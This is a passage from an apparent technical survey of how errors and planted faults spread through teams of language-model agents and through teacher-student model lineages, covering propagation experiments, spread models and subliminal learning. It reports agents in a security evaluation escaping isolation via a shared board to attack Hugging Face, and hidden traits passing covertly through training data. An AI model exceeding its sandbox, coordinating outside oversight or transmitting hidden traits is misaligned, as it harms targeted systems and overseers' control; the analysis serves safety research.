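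If no stable argument exists, an honest prover may fail to establish a true claim, but the proof still protects against dishonest provers. The assumption therefore limits how many questions the method can answer more than how far its answers can be trusted. The result also assumes that the judge is right about the claims at the bottom of the tree and that training brings both systems close to their best strategies.

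A scientific claim supported by several separate experiments could well have a stable argument. A long mathematical proof is less likely to have one if a single wrong step would invalidate it and there is no other way to prove the result.

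## Measured spread in systems of language models, and networks that are not trees

Most of the results for downward spread depend on the reproduction number m, but hardly anyone has measured it in a tree of agents. In the closest experiments, researchers put a fault into one agent of a small team, then count how many others adopt it or measure how much worse the team's answers get. Many of these teams aren't trees, because their agents reply to each other, talk in rounds or share a message history.

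### A tracer error in six frameworks

*From Spark to Fire* planted one harmless error in teams of three or four agents, across six common agent frameworks. The error was a plausible but outdated notice, placed in the first agent's standing instructions, that a data source had moved. An agent counted as having adopted the notice if its output repeated or relied on it without rejecting it.

In five of the six frameworks, every agent adopted the notice in every run, even though some teams included a reviewer. The exception was a chain of four agents built with LangChain, where an average of 89% of agents adopted it. If the first agent always adopted the notice and each later agent copied it only from the one before, the transmission probability p was about 0.92.

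Such a high p may not hold for ordinary mistakes. Models are trained to follow their standing instructions, and a notice about a data source is hard to check from inside a conversation, while a wrong sum in a report is easier to doubt.

In the two frameworks that use a coordinator, CrewAI and LangGraph, the researchers also compared planting an error in the coordinator with planting it in a worker. From the coordinator, the error reached every agent. From a worker, it contaminated an average of 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. One worker is already 25% of a team of four, so either these figures leave out the starting agent or that agent often didn't use the error. In LangGraph, the coordinator calls one worker at a time and may never have called the contaminated one in some runs.

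The coordinators therefore stopped most errors from below, while the workers accepted whatever came from above. This is plausible because a coordinator sees the results of several workers, and a worker often sees little besides its instructions.

### One faulty agent in different structures

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured the damage to the final answer instead. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. They either rewrote that agent's role description so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and worked on programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and comparing other models' answers.

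Scores fell by 23.7% on average in linear systems, where each agent hands its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat ones, where agents talk as equals. In the systems that the paper calls hierarchical, they fell by only 5.5%. (The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for these systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault.)

The difference between the hierarchical and linear systems may come mostly from whether they compared several answers or depended on a single one. One of the two hierarchical systems was a pair of debaters with a judge, and the other was a group of four agents. In both, another agent reviewed the faulty agent's answer and could compare it with other answers to the same question. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the programmer, which wrote the only version of the code. These results therefore don't show that deep trees are safe.

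When Huang and colleagues moved the fault to the agent that hands out the work, programming scores fell further, from 29.3 to 25.3 in one system and from 26.8 to 22.0 in another. That is about seven or eight more failures on a test of 164 problems. The tracer experiment also found a larger effect from this position, but the gap between the two positions was much wider there.

The size of an error also mattered, but larger errors sometimes did less harm. In three systems, performance improved when the share of faulty lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, because the other agents noticed the problem and asked for corrections. Planted errors sometimes even raised the final score. In one example, an agent spotted the planted bug and asked for a fix, and the programmer repaired an older bug at the same time. In the model, an error can only spread or stop, so no value of p can describe these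 improvements.

The researchers then tested two checks in a linear system of three agents: telling every agent to challenge what it received, and adding an inspector to review and correct every message. Without these checks, a programmer agent with a rewritten role description had cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Challenges raised it to 70.7, the inspector to 74.4, and both together to 75.0, which recovers 96% of the loss. Against inserted errors, the inspector alone recovered 76%. These percentages are closer to a catch rate c than most published figures because they count only repaired errors, but they come from one short chain with one known source of faults.

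### What "error amplification" measures

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They reported an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. These factors look like direct measurements of m.

The current version of the paper defines two factors under this name. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and it is only about 1.1 to 1.3. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which the researchers estimated by analysing the tokens in records of the runs. They define the trace-level factor as a measure of the extra computation caused by coordination failures.

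Neither figure can be a ratio of failure rates. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, so even a team that always failed would fail only 1.9 times as often. The 17.2 figure also cannot be a reproduction number, because it describes agents that work alone and exchange no messages. The system joins their outputs without comparing them. No agent can contaminate another, so m between agents is zero.

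The figures are easy to misread without their definition. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) places them beside a theorem that a system of n independent agents fails at most n times as often as a single agent. The independent teams had three agents, so 17.2 would contradict the theorem if it were a ratio of failure rates.

The average success rates that Kim, Gu and colleagues report imply that independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, and teams with a coordinator 1.01 times as often. Results differed widely between tasks. On financial analysis, a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In a crafting game whose steps have to happen in order, it lowered the rate from 57% to 28%. The trace-level factor had no significant effect by itself in the paper's statistical model of success, so there is little reason to use it to predict failures.

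### When agents hear from several others, or talk in rounds

In a tree of delegated work, a node has one parent and receives a given error once, but an agent in a group conversation can receive the same error in messages from several others, and then again in the next round.

*From Spark to Fire* describes this with two rates. In every round, each contaminated neighbour contaminates a sound agent with probability β, the adoption rate, and a contaminated agent recovers with probability δ, the recovery rate. If an agent has j contaminated neighbours, its chance of adopting the error in that round is

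1 − (1 − β)^j.

With β = 0.2, the chance is 20% for one contaminated neighbour and 67% for five.

Extra rounds also raise the risk from a single neighbour. Suppose a contaminated parent keeps talking to a child until the parent recovers. The child adopts the error in the first round with probability β. If it doesn't, and the parent hasn't recovered, the two are back where they started. The probability p that the child adopts the error at some point is therefore

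p = β + (1 − β)(1 − δ)p, which gives p = β/(β + δ − βδ).

With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, p is 83%. In a tree with three children per node, m is 0.6 for a single message and 2.5 for a long conversation, so a spread that would die out with single messages can grow with long conversations.

In the model, sound neighbours have no effect on whether an agent adopts a wrong answer. An agent that hears one wrong answer and four right ones is as likely to adopt the wrong one as if it had heard only that one. This assumption may be reasonable when agents pass on a notice that nobody contradicts, but it isn't when they vote.

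The researchers estimated β and δ by tracking a random codeword instead of an error. In each trial, they gave the codeword to one of five agents and let the agents interact for five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each arrangement and counted an agent as contaminated if its output contained the exact codeword. The table shows the fitted rates for three arrangements. The last column gives the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, which the spread criterion uses.

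| Arrangement | Adoption rate β | Recovery rate δ | Agents with the codeword at the end | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% | 0 |
| Coordinator and four workers | 0.67 | 0 | 100% | 2 |
| Everyone hears everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% | 4 |

The model fits the average curves closely, but that isn't a hard test, because the model has two free rates and each curve has only four points. The fit also gives every agent the same starting probability, the first-round average, so it ignores where the codeword entered. An agent can repeat a meaningless codeword without believing anything, so the rates are better evidence about copying than about accepting mistakes.

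The adoption rate evidently isn't a fixed property of a model. It is 0.92 when an agent hears from one other agent and 0.37 when it hears from four. A developer who measures how often one agent misleads another can't assume the same rate holds in a group.

### The eigenvalue criterion and where it fails

Early in a spread, few agents are contaminated, so a sound agent rarely has two contaminated neighbours at once. Its chance of adopting the error is then close to β times the sum of its neighbours' contamination probabilities. Let s be the list of all the agents' probabilities, and let A be the link matrix, which has a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 everywhere else. Each round then multiplies s by

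(1 − δ)I + βA,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves s unchanged. If messages can circulate among all the agents, the spread eventually grows by a factor of 1 − δ + βΛ per round, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of A. It grows when this factor is above 1, which means

βΛ > δ.

In a network where messages can return, Λ is the factor by which the number of copies of a message would grow each round in the long run if every agent repeated everything it heard. With five agents who all hear one another, each message produces four copies, so Λ = 4. With a coordinator and four workers, a message from the coordinator goes to all four workers, and each sends one copy back. The number of copies quadruples every two rounds, so Λ = 2.

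Λ is zero in any one-way tree, so the criterion predicts no early growth for the chain in the table. However, 92% of the chain's agents had the codeword at the end.

The problem is clearer in a tree with more children per node. If the root of the 121-node tree is contaminated, with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, then after one round it is still contaminated with probability 0.8, and on average 1.5 of its three children are contaminated, for an average total of 2.3 nodes. Under the approximation behind the criterion, the total grows by a factor of 2.3 each round until the error reaches the leaves, which gives 28 nodes after four rounds. This is an overestimate, because the approximation lets an agent adopt the error twice. The spread eventually dies out, because nothing can contaminate the root again after it recovers.

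For the first d rounds, the growth factor in a tree is 1 − δ + βb. The criterion for growth in a tree is therefore βb > δ, with the number of children, b, in place of the eigenvalue.

The criterion is also of little use when agents almost never recover. If δ is zero, any positive β satisfies it as long as messages can return to an agent. In a LangGraph team with a planted false claim, the fitted β was 0.42 and 80% of agents ended up with the error. A message filter lowered β to 0.07, equivalent to a catch rate of 83%, and 18% of agents ended up with the error. The filter's stricter setting cut this to 4%. The criterion predicted growth in all three cases.

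The same theory suggests that the worst agent for an error to start in is the one with the largest entry in the eigenvector for Λ. In a team with a coordinator, that is the coordinator, as the tracer experiment confirmed. But with three workers, the coordinator's entry is only √3 (about 1.7) times a worker's, while errors from the coordinator reached six to ten times as many agents as errors from a worker.

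### Predicting a system's errors from its agents

Yu and colleagues avoid the long-run assumption with a model called REPA, which adds up the routes an error can take. They run the same task with and without a planted error. Another language model, the observer, then scores how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1. It does this separately for each of four kinds of error, such as factual mistakes and departures from the source.

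From these scores, they estimate two things for each agent. The first is how changes in the original source and in other agents' outputs combine into a change in the agent's input. The second is how strongly the agent's output responds to that change. Let W be the matrix of effects that a change in one agent's output has on the outputs of the agents that read it. The effect over all routes is

I + W + W² + … + W^L,

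where L is the number of links in the longest route. W covers the effects over one link, W² over two links, and so on.

In a regular tree with one kind of error and the same response p on every link, the effects of the root on all nodes add up to 1 + bp + (bp)² + … + (bp)^d, which is the expected number of contaminated nodes in the branching process. REPA extends the sum to agents that respond differently from one another and read several inputs. It treats every call to an agent as a new node, so a conversation over several rounds becomes a longer one-way network, and the sum always has finitely many terms.

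Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models and six workflows, including pipelines, debates and hierarchies. They fitted the responses on one set of questions and made predictions for another. The rank correlation between predicted and measured sensitivity to errors averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for direct regression. REPA also identifies the agent whose output worsened more than its inputs explain. Giving that agent retrieved documents raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens.

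A rank correlation shows that REPA puts conditions in roughly the right order, from least to most sensitive, but not that the predicted sizes are right. The paper says its scores don't measure the probability that a task fails. The same observer scores the agents and the final output, so a bias in its scoring could make the predictions look better than they are.

REPA also assumes that responses are linear, so an error twice as large should cause twice the change. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, other agents sometimes caught an error because it was large. REPA may therefore work best for errors similar in size to those used to fit it.

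### Enough links to be right, few enough to contain errors

Links carry correct answers as well as errors, so cutting links to contain errors also stops some correct answers from spreading. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) works out when a network can have enough links for accurate votes but too few for errors to multiply.

For accuracy, each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and its k neighbours' answers. If each answer is independently right 65% of the time, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours for its vote to be right 90% of the time.

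For spread, let τ be the average number of times a contaminated agent exposes each neighbour before someone corrects it, and q the probability that an exposed agent adopts the error. If everyone has k neighbours, a contaminated agent contaminates about qτk others, which plays the role of m and has to stay below 1. A network that meets both conditions therefore needs

16 ≤ k < 1/(qτ).

In an example with 32 agents and τ = 0.12, each agent needs at least 16 neighbours. If q is 1/3, any number from 16 to 24 works. If q is 2/3, each agent could have at most 12, so no network meets both conditions. Rearranging the links wouldn't help, because the largest eigenvalue of a network of two-way links is at least the average number of neighbours, which here must be at least 16.

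The accuracy condition is probably too optimistic for language models. If errors are correlated as in Liu and colleagues' model, an agent's vote can't be right more than 1 − 0.35ρ of the time, however many neighbours it has. That limit is below 90% when ρ is above 0.29.

More links increase the spread only if each link stays equally strong. If a contaminated agent divides a fixed amount of exposure among its k neighbours, doubling k halves each neighbour's exposure, so the number it contaminates early on doesn't depend on k. A tree would behave the same way if p fell in proportion to 1/b, leaving m unchanged. A fixed total might fit a person who has to call everyone separately, but it fits agents less well, since an instruction copied to ten agents is as persuasive to each as one sent to a single agent.

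The result of the codeword test in *From Spark to Fire* falls between the two assumptions. β was 0.92 in the chain, where each agent's output had one reader, and 0.37 in the group conversation, where it had four. A fixed budget would have lowered β to 0.23.

In simulations by Niu and colleagues, spread increased gradually around the threshold, as it does in shallow trees. With 32 agents and q = 1/3, raising the number of neighbours per agent from 16 to 30 increased qτk from 0.64 to 1.2, and the chance that an error reached at least seven agents from 4.6% to 19.6%.

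They also ran an experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3. Each agent had a private source and heard a false report from a contaminated neighbour, with a stated reliability for both. When every agent had two neighbours, a seeded error contaminated an average of 0.67 neighbours. The average was 1.33 with four neighbours and 1.67 with five. In each case, a third of the exposed neighbours were contaminated.

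The experiment's design fixed that fraction. The false report had a stated reliability of 80%, and only two of the six private sources had a lower stated reliability. The model followed the more reliable source in every decision, and answered that it was unsure when the two were equally reliable. Niu and colleagues therefore call this a test of instruction-following. The experiment confirms that m is the number of neighbours times the transmission probability when that probability is fixed, but it doesn't measure how readily language models accept one another's claims.

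The design also explains why the error stopped spreading. On average, only a third of the other five agents could ever adopt it. In the 12 tasks that the researchers ran to the end, the error reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and 33% in both denser networks. With four neighbours each, it had already reached every agent that could adopt it.

### A shared board

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on a shared board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

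An agent that posts on a shared board can reach every other agent in one step, whatever its position in the original plan, so the network isn't a tree. No subtree limits how far a bad idea spreads, and the idea can return to its author with support from other agents. The board also keeps old messages, so an agent that starts later can adopt an idea that its author has already dropped.

If all 1,200 agents read everything, the largest eigenvalue is 1,199. Even if a tenth of contaminated agents recovered in every round, β would have to be below about one in 12,000 to keep the contamination from growing. If the agents had been isolated, each agent's idea would have reached only that agent.

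The number of participants isn't enough to tell how much of this was contagion, because similar agents with similar tasks can arrive at the same idea separately, as voters that share a misunderstanding do. Estimating m from the messages would require knowing which agents changed their behavior after reading which post.

### Traits that pass from model to model

Flaws in a family tree of fine-tuned models can only pass downwards, so such a tree fits the downward model better than most teams of agents do. But models can also inherit traits without inheriting weights. Developers often train a student model on text written by another model, its teacher, and the student can pick up traits that aren't visible in that text.

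In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number sequence and trained a student model on the rest. The student, which started from the same base model as the teacher, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. A tendency towards harmful answers could pass from teacher to student in the same way. The effect usually disappeared when the two came from different base models.

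Cloud and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain why a common starting point matters. In simplified form, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. Their outputs on a given input then differ by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One step of training the student to match the teacher changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J. The dot product of this change with Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative, so the step can't lead away from the teacher, even if the training text has nothing to do with the trait. The approximation no longer holds if the two models start from very different weights.

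In a tree of teachers and students, the branching factor m for hidden traits should therefore count only students that share the teacher's base model. If three of a teacher's ten students share its base model, m is at most about 3. A false statement written openly in the training text can still pass to all ten.

Filtering the text for signs of the trait doesn't reliably stop this kind of transmission, but Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. They traced most of the effect to a few tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have produced different output. The transmission probability may therefore depend heavily on how a developer prepares the data, so the jump from 12% to 60% isn't necessarily typical.

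Evidence on the family trees of real models comes mainly from public records. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Families varied widely in size and structure, and models in the same family shared more traits than unrelated models did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent.

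Simple inheritance with rare, independent changes can't produce this pattern. Suppose each child changes a yes-or-no trait with probability f, independently of its siblings. A child matches its parent with probability 1 − f, and two siblings match each other with probability (1 − f)² + f². The second probability is larger only if f is above one half. So either most children change the trait or siblings change it together, as they might when one developer publishes several versions.

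Laufer and colleagues studied traits such as licences, supported languages and the text of model descriptions, which developers can change deliberately. A hidden flaw in the base model might last longer, since nobody is trying to remove it. Measuring that would require testing for the same flaw in a parent model and a large sample of its descendants.
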